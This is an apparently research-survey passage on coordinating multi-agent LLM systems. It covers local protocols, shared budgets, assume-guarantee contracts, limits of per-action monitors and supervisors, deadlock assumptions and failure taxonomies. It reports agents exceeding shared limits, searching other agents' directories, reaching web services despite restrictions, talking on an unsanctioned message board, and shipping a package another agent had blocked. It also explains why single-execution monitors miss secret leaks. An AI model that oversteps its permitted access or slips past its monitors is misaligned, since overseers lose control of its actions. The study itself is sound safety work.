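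Better reasoning cannot replace missing information. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that an agent can always choose a valid action exactly when all the situations it cannot tell apart share a valid action. This resembles the condition on sends in subset projection. Heng tested the result on tasks in which teams change, undo and restore a shared setting. When the last event is hidden, three histories look identical but require three different answers. A language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the event, but only 12 to 17 when it could not, about what guessing would achieve. Longer reasoning, majority votes and additional reviewer roles did not significantly improve the score. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought it back to 40.

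### A shared budget

Suppose Planner and Executor may spend at most $100 in total on cloud servers. Either agent may spend all $100 if the other spends nothing, so each agent's projection allows $100. If both spend that much, the total is $200.

A fixed split of $50 each is safe, but it forbids Planner to spend $80 while Executor spends $10, which the rule allows. In whole dollars, there are 5,151 ways for two agents to spend at most $100 between them. The equal split permits 2,601 of these, about half, and any other fixed split permits fewer. With three agents an equal split permits about 23%, and with five about 4%. These percentages count all outcomes equally, so a designer who can predict what each agent will need can choose a split that rules out far fewer of the outcomes likely to occur.

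Agents can recover most of the loss by passing on allowance that they do not need:

| Step | Planner may spend | Executor may spend | In transit | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
| Executor gives up $30 and sends it | $50 | $20 | $30 | $0 |
| Planner receives it | $80 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Planner spends $80, Executor $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 | $90 |

Each row adds up to $100. Executor has to reduce its allowance before it sends the message, or both agents could spend the same $30. The network must not deliver the transfer more than once. With enough transfers, the agents can reach any permitted division of the money. However, Planner may have to wait, and Executor has to decide early what it will not need. Concordat uses the same principle when one agent hands work to another.

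Another solution is to give the whole budget to one owner that checks every expense. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each expense is acceptable on its own, so two separate checks would approve both, even though they total $105,000. Sterling has the agents submit their expenses to a "meta-agent" that sees the total and can refuse one.

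Telling the agents the total is not enough to keep them within it. In an experiment by Heng, three agents shared a limit of 20 commands on a task from the benchmark TeamBench. They exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five when they could see the current count. When software kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference is large. The agents that could see the count may have exceeded the limit because they acted at the same moment, or because the models ignored the count.

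Even a single owner can exceed the limit if nobody knows in advance how many tokens a model call will use. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that software learns this number only after the call has finished. A monitor can then stop the next call but cannot undo one that has already exceeded the limit. To keep a strict limit, it would have to reserve the maximum number of tokens each call could use before the call starts.

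The budget also shows that designers can't always rely on general theorems about local checking. According to *Semantic Fusion* (2026), a system is safe if every agent satisfies the safety property on its own slice of the shared memory. This cannot hold for a budget when each slice contains only one agent's spending, because both slices can show $100, which is within the limit, while the total exceeds it.

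Agents that compare their plans in pairs can also miss a problem. Heng gives an example in which A and B must choose the same value, B and C must choose the same value, and A and C must choose different ones. Each pair can satisfy its own rule, but no set of choices satisfies all three rules. A result from database theory guarantees that checking pairs is enough if the links between agents form a tree, such as a chain or a hub with spokes. If the links form a loop, someone has to check the whole loop.

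### Searching for local programs

A designer who accepts some loss might use an algorithm to find local programs that obey the rule whatever inputs they receive. Computer scientists call this distributed synthesis. The algorithm takes the rule, usually written as a temporal logic formula, and an architecture that specifies what each process can observe and where it can send information.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether processes can be given programs that together satisfy a global rule. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) recounts that this is true even for two processes, if each receives different inputs. The proof uses a rule that requires both processes to write out the steps of a computation and compares their outputs at certain moments. Neither process can see how far the other has got, so each has to write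 out the real computation. Deciding whether suitable programs exist would then mean deciding whether the computation ever halts.

Finkbeiner and Schewe later showed that the problem is decidable exactly when the processes can be ordered by how much they know about the inputs, as in a pipeline. It is undecidable if there is an information fork, where two processes each know something that the other does not. For example, a system has a fork if Planner reads error reports hidden from Reviewer, and Reviewer reads security notes hidden from Planner.

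*Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) states the result more carefully: for each architecture with a fork, the problem is undecidable for at least one rule. Other rules can still be easy. The budget, for example, has a simple solution in any architecture because the agents can split it in advance.

Decidability also depends on the model. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) gives an algorithm for tree-shaped systems in which processes synchronise directly and each process has its own rule. Its running time is exponential for one server whose clients do not communicate with each other, and grows much faster as the tree gets deeper. *Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) shows that if all processes must run the same program, the problem can be undecidable even without a fork.

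Dividing a protocol is easier than synthesis because the designer has already decided who sends what to whom. A synthesis algorithm has to generate the messages along with the programs.

### Contracts between agents

Designers can also choose the local rules themselves and prove that they are sufficient. An assume-guarantee contract states what one agent guarantees as long as the agents around it meet certain assumptions. Suppose Executor must never deploy a version that failed its tests:

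```
Reviewer   guarantees:  approves only versions that passed the tests

Executor   assumes:     Reviewer approves only versions that passed the tests
           guarantees:  deploys only versions that passed the tests
```

Executor can meet its contract by deploying only approved versions. It doesn't need to see the test results, because Reviewer guarantees what Executor's contract assumes.

Two agents may also rely on each other's guarantees. This is sound for safety rules if each agent keeps its guarantee at every step as long as the other has kept its own at all earlier steps. Neither agent can then be the first to break its guarantee, so both guarantees always hold. The same reasoning can fail for liveness rules, because two agents that each promise to act after the other may both wait forever.

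Contracts only have to imply the global rule, so they may forbid more than necessary, which the test for division without loss does not allow. For example, the budget's 50/50 split is a pair of contracts with no assumptions. Contracts therefore cover many rules that fail the test, but someone has to invent them, and an agent still can't act on information it never receives.

### Rules that compare executions

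The rules so far apply to one execution at a time, but rules about secrets often require comparing several. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose the user is free at 10 and at 11. The assistant offers 10 if the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and 11 if it is a confidential interview. Each offer is harmless alone, but the choice between them depends on the secret, which can only be seen by comparing the two cases.

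Researchers call rules about a whole set of executions hyperproperties. In simplified notation, this one reads:

```
for any two possible executions t and t′ of the system:
if    public(t) = public(t′)  and  D(private(t)) = D(private(t′))
then  α(output(t)) = α(output(t′))
```

D keeps the part of the private information that the assistant may use, which in this case is which times are free. α keeps the part of the output that is relevant to the policy, such as the time offered.

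Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges executions one at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a rule. A system with only one possible execution always obeys the rule, because that execution can only be compared with itself. Any execution could be the only one its system allows, so a monitor that blocked it would raise a false alarm on that system, however capable the model behind the monitor.

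The theorem matters only if the permitted information leaves the agent some choice. A designer could remove the choice by requiring the assistant always to offer the earliest free time, which an ordinary monitor can check. Like the fixed budget split, this rule is safe but forbids harmless behaviour. Pandey and colleagues also suggest prevention by having the agent compute its answer from the permitted information alone. Without either measure, a designer has to accept false alarms, audit the agent offline or compare its executions.

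Comparison does not give certainty either, because a language model's offers can differ by chance even when the secret has no influence on them. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can always determine whether the secret influenced the choice.

The theorem comes from work on single agents, but it also covers a supervisor that sees every agent, because the supervisor still sees only one execution. Teams also have rules that can't be checked from one execution, such as the rule that Reviewer must not be able to tell Planner's dummy plans from real ones. A successful plain merge is only partial evidence that Reviewer can't tell them apart, since the wording of the plans could still reveal the test.

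In one experiment, nine language models judged the assistant's actions one by one in ten versions of the scheduling problem, three times each. Eight models never blocked an action. The ninth blocked one in 3 of 30 trials, close to its rate on harmless examples. When the models saw both executions together, eight detected the problem every time and one detected it in 17 of 30 trials. The first result was nearly inevitable because the individual actions contained nothing wrong. The second is more informative, but the researchers supplied two executions that differed only in the secret, and an auditor would first have to produce such a pair.

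Per-action checks can also miss rules that don't need a comparison. In another test, a rule limited the total amount of calendar information an agent could disclose. Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. Checking each action against the user's task still left 20 violations, but a guard that tracked the total prevented all of them without blocking any harmless runs. A model may also obey a rule that its monitor could not enforce. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no leak in 80 scheduling trials.

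### A supervisor that sees everything

Some researchers avoid dividing the rule and give it to a supervisor that sees all the agents. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, built one that intercepts both the messages between agents and their actions. Before the system starts, a language model translates the written policy into logical rules over true-or-false statements. For example, "do not publish sensitive information" becomes

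```
not (sensitive_info and publish_content)
```

Four components oversee the agents while they run. A state tracker uses a language model to decide which statements are true. To save time, it checks only those that seem relevant or that the attempted action requires. A policy verifier finds the rules that the action would break. A threat watcher keeps a risk score for each agent, and a referee makes the final decision. A stronger model reviews the case before the referee blocks an action.

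On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, QuadSentinel blocked 85.2% of the harmful tasks and 2.3% of the harmless ones while supervising a team of GPT-4o agents. These rates are consistent with 88 tasks of each kind, with 13 harmful tasks missed and 2 harmless ones blocked. Putting the policy in the same team's prompt instead gave rates of 82.4% and 5.2%, so the supervisor's advantage was modest. Yang and colleagues also report better results than two earlier guards, but those guards supervised a single model on this benchmark rather than a team.

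The supervisor used 95% as many tokens as the agents and added 33% to the running time. Without the second review, the supervisor caught every unsafe case but also blocked 34.1% of the safe ones.

These tests do not show how well a supervisor enforces rules that cannot be divided among agents. Most of AgentHarm's tasks are harmful because of what the user requests, and nothing in the benchmark resembles a shared budget. QuadSentinel could represent a budget with a statement such as "this expense would exceed the limit", but a language model would have to judge the total correctly.

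Ordinary code is more reliable for such rules. Sterling's meta-agent checks every proposed change against a list of conditions before the change takes effect. Sterling proves that these conditions hold whatever the other agents propose, although a person with authority over the system can override them. *Tether* (2026) adds a way to check the policy itself. A language model tries to prove that the policy protects secret data in executions of any length, and the proof assistant Lean checks the proof. This is useful because realistic policies are long. The one in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules.

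A supervisor also needs access to everything relevant. One company can arrange this for its own agents, but competing companies may not want to show their messages to a common supervisor. If the supervisor fails, every agent has to either stop or continue without protection.

Blocking actions can also prevent useful work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study on τ-bench in which guards stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often found another unsafe route. This finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the main claims in this field their lowest certainty rating. Such heavy losses are not inevitable, since Concordat and XFlow lost far fewer tasks on versions of the same benchmark.

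### Contracts that hold with some probability

Supervisors built on language models make mistakes, and so do agents bound by contracts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes contracts that hold with a stated probability. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. One layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and policies, another checks whether conditions in the building are suitable, and a third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

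Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold. Then

```
P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ – 2
P(safe) = p₁ · P(2 holds | 1 holds) · P(3 holds | 1 and 2 hold)
```

The inequality holds even if the layers tend to fail together. If each of the three guarantees holds with probability 0.99, the system is safe with probability at least 0.97. The bound is much weaker for large teams. With 20 agents at 0.99 each, it is only 0.80.

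Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that a three-layer system is safe, which includes adding the probability of joint failure for each pair of layers. As printed, the bound is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time, always together with the others. The system is then safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 – 2 + 0.3 = 1. Adding the joint-failure probabilities for only two of the three pairs gives a correct bound. The error matters because, as Bensalem and colleagues themselves warn, layers that use the same language model may well fail together.

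Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are necessary because information becomes available at different times. A plan can be checked before the robot moves, but the state of the building can be checked only when the robot arrives, and a movement only while it happens. This is a good reason to check at three different times. But they count a single program that performs all three checks as three hidden layers, so their claim is partly a matter of definition.

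Bensalem and colleagues leave open how to estimate the probabilities, which is the main practical problem. Each step of a language-model agent depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical guarantees for independent samples do not apply. Developers would also have to repeat all the measurements after replacing the model. The framework covers only a single agent. To extend it to teams, Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction in a message back to a person who was allowed to give it. They have not yet worked out how failures shared between agents would change the bounds.

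## Whether deadlock freedom carries over to language-model agents

Agents that have each received a local protocol still have to carry it out without getting stuck. The theorems on deadlock freedom promise this, but they describe mathematical models of agents. ZipperGen's theorem, for example, treats a call to a language model as a function that returns a value of the right type. The guarantees in the first three views mostly rest on six assumptions:

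- Every local step ends.
- Every message has the declared type.
- Channels lose and reorder nothing.
- No agent crashes.
- The set of roles is fixed.
- Agents communicate only through the declared channels.

Language-model agents can violate all six, and the approval protocol fails differently each time.

### Steps that never end

If the model behind Reviewer gets stuck in a long series of tool calls and never answers, Executor waits forever. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that every partial run could continue to a complete one, and this run could still finish if the approval came. Bollig and colleagues do not claim that model calls always terminate, and they leave non-terminating calls for future work.

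Timed session types attach time limits to sends and receives. A checker can then find limits that contradict each other, such as when Reviewer has ten minutes to answer but Executor waits only five. But a type cannot make a model answer on time, so the running system also needs timeouts, and the protocol has to specify what happens after a timeout.

If the model decides whether to keep waiting, it may proceed too early. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, prevented deadlocks by notifying an agent when its waiting time ran out. The agents in charge then routinely submitted their final document before the others had replied. An Executor that behaved like this would deploy without approval, which is worse than a deadlock.

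A timeout also lets two roles resolve the same choice at once, because Executor may give up just as Reviewer sends its approval. In the looping protocol, Executor could then mistake the late approval for approval of the next deployment. Numbering the decisions, as BSPL does, prevents this.

### Malformed, lost and repeated messages

If Reviewer writes "Looks fine, ship it" where the protocol expects "approve-deploy", Executor has no step that accepts the message. Format errors like this used to be common. *MASLab* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the AgentVerse framework ran on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the incorrect outputs did not give an answer in the required format.

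Software around the model can catch most of these errors. XFlow, for example, parses every reply into the outputs the workflow declares, and Li, Peng and colleagues list retries and schema-guided decoding among the ways to get a valid reply. But retries can run out, and then the step never produces a value. Also, a model that may only answer "approve" or "refuse" will pick one even when it should ask a question.

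The assumption about channels is the easiest to satisfy because ordinary network software already resends lost messages and restores their order. But resending can create duplicates. In the looping protocol, Executor could mistake a second copy of one approval for approval of the next deployment, before Reviewer has looked at it. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes at-least-once delivery as the default for reliable transport and deduplication as an extra, so a designer who relies on the theorems needs to include deduplication.

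Some theories model an unreliable network directly. Le Brun and Dardha's theory covers lost, reordered and delayed messages, but it makes the properties of local protocols undecidable, as Barwell, Hou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types*.

### Crashes

Barwell and colleagues themselves deal with agents that crash and never return. The designer lists which roles are reliable. Wherever a role waits for a message from an unreliable one, the protocol gets an extra branch labelled "crash". No agent sends this label. The waiting role takes the branch when it detects that its partner has crashed. If only Reviewer can crash, the deploy branch of the approval protocol could look like this:

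```
Planner→Executor: deploy.  Planner→Reviewer: deploy.
(  Reviewer→Executor: approve-deploy.  Executor→Planner: done.     0
 + Reviewer→Executor: crash.           Executor→Planner: aborted.  0 )
```

Executor now aborts if Reviewer crashes. Planner needs the new message "done" to determine whether to finish or wait for "aborted". Barwell and colleagues prove that projection still guarantees deadlock freedom and liveness with these crash-handling branches. If every role is reliable, their theory reduces to the ordinary one.

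The proof assumes that a waiting role can tell whether its partner has crashed. When a model provider has sent nothing for three minutes, Executor can't tell a crash from a slow answer. Barwell and colleagues cite a theory by Viering and colleagues in which a role may act when it only suspects a crash. Agents also restart, which the crash-stop model excludes. A Reviewer that restarts without its history may approve the same deployment twice.

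Affine session types take a simpler approach and let a session end early. If Reviewer gives up, the others can stop too, so no agent waits forever. This suits the approval protocol until the deployment begins, after which stopping could leave half of the new version running.

### New agents and hidden channels

Suppose Planner notices a security risk and starts a second reviewer during the run. Executor's local protocol contains no message from this agent, so Executor never reads the reviewer's refusal and deploys anyway. Dynamic multirole session types let any number of agents join or leave a role. The designer still has to define the roles beforehand, so an agent with a newly invented job has no local protocol. ZipperGen can generate a new workflow during a run, but it also fixes the workers' names before that workflow starts. In one of the settings that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied,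 specialists joined a team over time, and their arrival frequently disrupted a division of work that had functioned before.

Agents can also affect each other outside the protocol. Suppose Executor locks the code repository while it waits for approval, and Reviewer needs the same lock to run its tests. Neither can continue. The protocol's messages are correct and every local program matches its projection, but the theorem covers only waiting on channels, not on locks. The designer could turn the lock into a role that receives requests. Since a single role has to make each choice, the protocol would have to fix in advance who asks for the lock first, or let another role decide.

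Hidden channels can also carry information that the protocol withholds. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that agents with unachievable goals searched other agents' directories and reached web services despite restrictions on web access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. No theory of projection can rule out such channels, so the operator has to close them through isolation, and the guarantees depend on how well that isolation works.

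### Agents that stay busy and still fail

Even if all six assumptions hold, a system without deadlocks can fail in other ways. For example, if Reviewer can send a plan back for revision, it may reject every version Planner submits. The system then loops endlessly without deadlocking, because some agent can always take a step. Meanwhile, Executor starves because it is waiting for a decision that never comes. This protocol would violate Pischke and Yoshida's liveness condition, and limiting the number of revisions would fix it. Reviewer may also approve a faulty version immediately, in which case the run ends on time and with every message in order, but the result is wrong.

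A benchmark called the dining philosophers shows how little the absence of deadlock can mean. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) scores language models on this task as follows:

```
reward = 1.0 · (no deadlock)  +  0.5 · (meals eaten)
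         – 0.3 · (unequal numbers of meals)  –  0.1 · (idling)
```

A group in which nobody eats can still earn 1.0 if it avoids deadlock and the penalty for idling, for instance by picking forks up and putting them down again.

Reports from deployed systems also describe many failures in which agents did too much. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents involving excessive token use, runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. Because the catalogue comes from work on token budgets, these incidents are to be expected in it, and it cannot show how common deadlocks are by comparison.

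Wrong answers can spread even when the exchange between agents is orderly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way.

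### Which observed failures a protocol would prevent

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify such failures. Six experts developed the categories from records of runs on seven multi-agent frameworks. They refined the definitions until independent annotators largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then helped extend the analysis to 1,642 records.

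The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three groups. System design problems account for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and verification problems for 23.5%. Many later papers quote different shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, for example, gives 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which come from an earlier version with about 200 records.

None of the 14 modes is a deadlock. One likely reason is that earlier studies of failures, as Shekkizhar and colleagues point out, assumed a single orchestrator, a shared workspace or a single client. Agents are unlikely to end up waiting for each other when an orchestrator calls them one at a time.

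A protocol can still help with some of the 14 modes. The following classification is our own and does not come from Cemri and colleagues. It assumes that software projects the protocol and enforces each agent's part:

| Effect of the protocol | Failure modes and their share of all failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes the failure | Restarting the conversation (2.2%), acting outside one's role (1.5%) | 3.7% |
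| Exposes the failure | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is over (12.4%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%), withholding information (0.9%) | 43.4% |
| Does not touch the failure | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), incorrect verification (9.1%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) | 53.0% |

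"Exposes" means the failure can still happen but simple software can notice it. If agents keep repeating a step, the record contains the same loop round after round, along with the role that decided to continue. A strict protocol would exclude some of these failures. If the protocol has no loop, for example, no agent can send the same request twice, and if the tester must send a message, the test can't be skipped. The share of excluded failures therefore lies between 4% and 47%. The upper figure is too optimistic, because an agent can also repeat steps privately, and a tester can send the required message after a superficial test.

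These percentages are shares of failures rather than of all runs, so they do not show how often a system with a protocol would succeed. They also depend on the frameworks, tasks and models sampled, and the models are now old.

Checking the content of messages could catch some of the failures in the last row. *Maat* (2026) proposes ordinary code that inspects every handoff between agents. The code would compare the output with the task's requirements and check that names and other details still match after the handoff, which could reveal that an agent had ignored another's input. The paper presents this mapping from checks to failure modes as conceptual and does not claim to have solved them.

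Shekkizhar and colleagues studied newer models in conditions closer to those that protocols were designed for. Each agent had an isolated workspace, private documents and its own client, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers analysed more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified 20 failure modes.

A projected protocol would exclude several of these failures. Agents often contacted nobody, even when they had a directory of possible partners, unless the task explicitly named what the others held. A local protocol can require that contact and stop an agent from submitting its work while answers are outstanding. In one software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK" and the release engineer shipped it anyway. If the security agent had owned the decision and software had enforced the protocol,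 the engineer would have had no step for shipping it.

Other failures would remain. In teams that grew over time, agents sometimes kept asking each other the same questions and never submitted anything. A protocol could expose this or limit the number of questions. But Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, and a protocol can only make the agent report that it has checked. A protocol also wouldn't prevent an agent from disclosing secrets in a permitted message. In one negotiation over a service failure, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and it passed all ten checks, although the vendor had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

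Software did most of the tagging in this study, and the researchers checked the important cases by hand. They claim only that these failures occur, not how often, so readers cannot derive percentages like those in the table from the study's 20 failure modes.

### What MCP and A2A specify

*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standards that developers today often use to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an application built on a language model to a server that offers data, tools and reusable prompts. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects a client to an agent. The agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, and answers a request with a message or a task. A task has an identifier and a state. It can end as completed, cancelled, failed or rejected, or pause for input or authorisation.

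The life cycle of an A2A task covers two parties. Suppose Planner asks Reviewer for a review, Reviewer asks Executor for test results, and Executor asks Planner for a configuration. Reviewer pauses its task until it gets the test results, Executor until it gets the configuration, and Planner until it gets the review. All three tasks are in a valid state, but the agents are deadlocked. A2A provides no description of the whole exchange that someone could check for such a cycle.

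Predoaia and colleagues built the same team of agents on both MCP and A2A. One agent generated a data model from a description, two others checked its syntax and its content, and a coordinator repeated the process until the model passed or the attempts ran out. With MCP, the developers had to write their own code to track conversations and tasks. A2A provided this tracking but was considerably more complex to use. In both versions, the coordinator's program set the order of the steps.

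Neither standard therefore offers a multiparty protocol from which to project local ones. The same gap seems to exist across the field. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine protocols by whom an agent communicates with, what messages contain, whether the protocol keeps session state, how agents find each other and how flexible the message formats are. None of these dimensions concerns the order of messages among three or more agents. Yuan and colleagues survey 18 protocols and find good support for delivery, formats and task life cycles, but little for clarifying requests or verifying results, which developers have to handle in prompts and their own code.

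Cemri and colleagues argue that standard message formats also don't remove the failures between agents. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced A2A with a direct relay, the results did not change systematically. A designer can still write a global protocol separately, project it and use A2A to carry the messages.

### The experiment that would settle the question

The most informative test would give the same models the same tasks under three conditions: the agents talk freely, their prompts contain the protocol, or software enforces each agent's projected part of it. Comparing the last two would separate the benefit of enforcement from that of clear instructions. The tasks would need at least three roles and a real possibility of deadlock. All groups would need the same timeouts, because a timeout can turn a deadlock into a premature answer. The researchers would have to count deadlocks,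 endless loops, starvation and wrong answers separately. They would also need about 300 runs without a deadlock to conclude with 95% confidence that the deadlock rate is below 1%.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The comparison by Sikaroudi covered only single agents.

The nearest experiment with several agents is by Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, who also used the dining philosophers. Five agents each chose a move at the same time: take the left fork, take the right fork, release or wait. In the standard version without messages, the share of runs that the benchmark counted as deadlocks ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random had a rate of 13%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini and changed the rules around it:

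| Condition | Runs counted as deadlocks |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Prompt with a rule for which fork to take first | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs. The contrast between one and three rounds fits the theory of choice. In a single round, all agents announce their plans at once, so none can respond to the others. With more rounds, they can settle who goes first. A projected protocol would settle this by letting one role decide. Even with three rounds, Gemini made the move it had announced only 76% of the time, so enforcement might still have changed its behaviour.

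Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment shows that the rules around a model can matter enormously. But in the standard version, five models under identical rules had very different rates, which contradicts their conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome.

The benchmark's definition of deadlock is also broader than the one in the theorems. An agent holding one fork can always release it, so a table where everyone holds one fork is not strictly deadlocked. The benchmark counts this as deadlock, along with runs that reach the 30-step limit before everyone has eaten enough. Claude Opus 4.5 had a deadlock rate of 60% even when the agents took turns, largely because it kept choosing to wait. A projected protocol could signal to such an agent that it was its turn, but only a timeout or a different model would get it to move.

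## Whether language models can write and repair the protocols

A planning model that writes a new protocol for every task may often produce faulty drafts with nobody there to fix them, so the method needs a way to handle them. ZipperGen rejects drafts with syntax or type errors and adds missing control messages itself. Syntropy discards bad drafts while the model is still writing them. TraceFix shows the model a run that goes wrong and has it repair the draft.

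### A planner that writes arithmetic workflows

Bollig and colleagues tested whether models can write workflows in ZipperGen's language. The planner received an arithmetic expression and had to divide the calculation among three calculator agents:

```
(2 – 4) · (2 + 3)  +  3 / (3 – x)        with x = 2 or x = 3
```

For x = 2 the result is –7. For x = 3 the last part divides by zero, so the whole expression counts as 0 by the experiment's convention. The planner therefore had to write a conditional that tests whether the denominator is zero. Its prompt described the language, the agents, the available actions and the convention, but contained no example workflow.

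If a draft failed the checks on syntax, types and variables, the model got it back with the error message and could try again, up to eight attempts in all. ZipperGen projected and ran the first draft that passed. Each model had ten runs, five for each value of x:

| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
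| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six wrong answers came from the same misreading. The models set only the quotient to 0 and then added it to the rest, which gives –10. This mistake changes the result only when x = 3, which causes a division by zero, so GPT-4.1 must have answered only one of its five such runs correctly. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts per workflow but answered four of its five correctly. Five runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model can write the language fluently and still produce the wrong workflow.

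ZipperGen could not detect the error. Both versions of the workflow are well typed, and both produce agents that cannot deadlock. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes from the same experiment that developers still need checks on the task itself.

All six models are old as of late 2026, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about current planners. Newer models probably make fewer syntax errors, but they can still misread an instruction, especially one that a person might also misread.

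ZipperGen limits what a generated workflow can do. By default, the workflow can only run a fixed sequence of supplied actions. It can use conditionals and loops only if the developer permits them. It cannot read the variables of the workflow that called it, and it returns a single declared result. However, a wrong workflow can still trigger a deployment if that is one of the supplied actions.

### Refining one agent's part

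Syntropy gives the model a smaller job. Yang Li, Ping Hou and Nobuko Yoshida, who describe it in *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models*, start from a local protocol that already works and have a model write variants of it. A refinement is a variant that can replace the original while all other roles stay the same. As in the third view, it may accept more messages than the original and choose from fewer messages to send. When messages wait in queues, it may also change the order of some steps:

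- A receive may move ahead of receives from other senders.
- A send may move ahead of receives, and ahead of sends to other roles.

Their example comes from federated learning, where several clients train a shared model on their own data. An aggregator reads an update from client p and then one from client q, sends the model store m either a standard or a weighted result, and starts again. Syntropy writes this as text that a language model can continue:

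```
REC_X_OPEN  p?upd_p;  q?upd_q;  lbrace  m!std; REC_X_CLOSE,  m!wtd; REC_X_CLOSE  rbrace
```

The words `lbrace` and `rbrace` enclose the alternatives, `REC_X_OPEN` starts a loop, and each `REC_X_CLOSE` jumps back to the start of that loop. A refined aggregator may read q's update first, or always send the standard result. It must not skip q's update, because q will still send it.

Li, Hou and Yoshida fine-tuned five open models on 10,800 pairs, each a local protocol and a refinement of it. While a model writes, a filter parses the unfinished text after every token and discards it if no continuation could make it valid. A stricter checker then tests every finished draft. Because refinement is undecidable with queues, this checker rejects some valid refinements, but accepts no invalid ones.

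On 100 test protocols, 60.4% of the main model's grammatical outputs were valid without these checks and 99.2% with them. Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because the final check is based on the same algorithm the researchers used to measure validity.

Two frontier models also received the same prompts, without fine-tuning or checks. GPT-5.5 produced at least one refinement for only 18% of the protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4%, while all five fine-tuned models covered every protocol. Yet 99.3% of GPT-5.5's grammatical outputs were valid. An unchanged copy also counts as a refinement, so either model could have reached full coverage by repeating its input. Their low coverage therefore probably reflects how they responded to this prompt more than their ability to refine protocols.

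A refinement keeps the communication working but can defeat its purpose. Suppose Reviewer reads a plan and then either approves or refuses it. Both variants below are valid refinements:

```
Original                  Reviewer◁Planner?plan.  (  Reviewer▷Executor!approved. 0

+ Reviewer▷Executor!refused.  0 )

Never refuses             Reviewer◁Planner?plan.  Reviewer▷Executor!approved.  0

Approves before reading   Reviewer▷Executor!approved.  Reviewer◁Planner?plan.  0
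```

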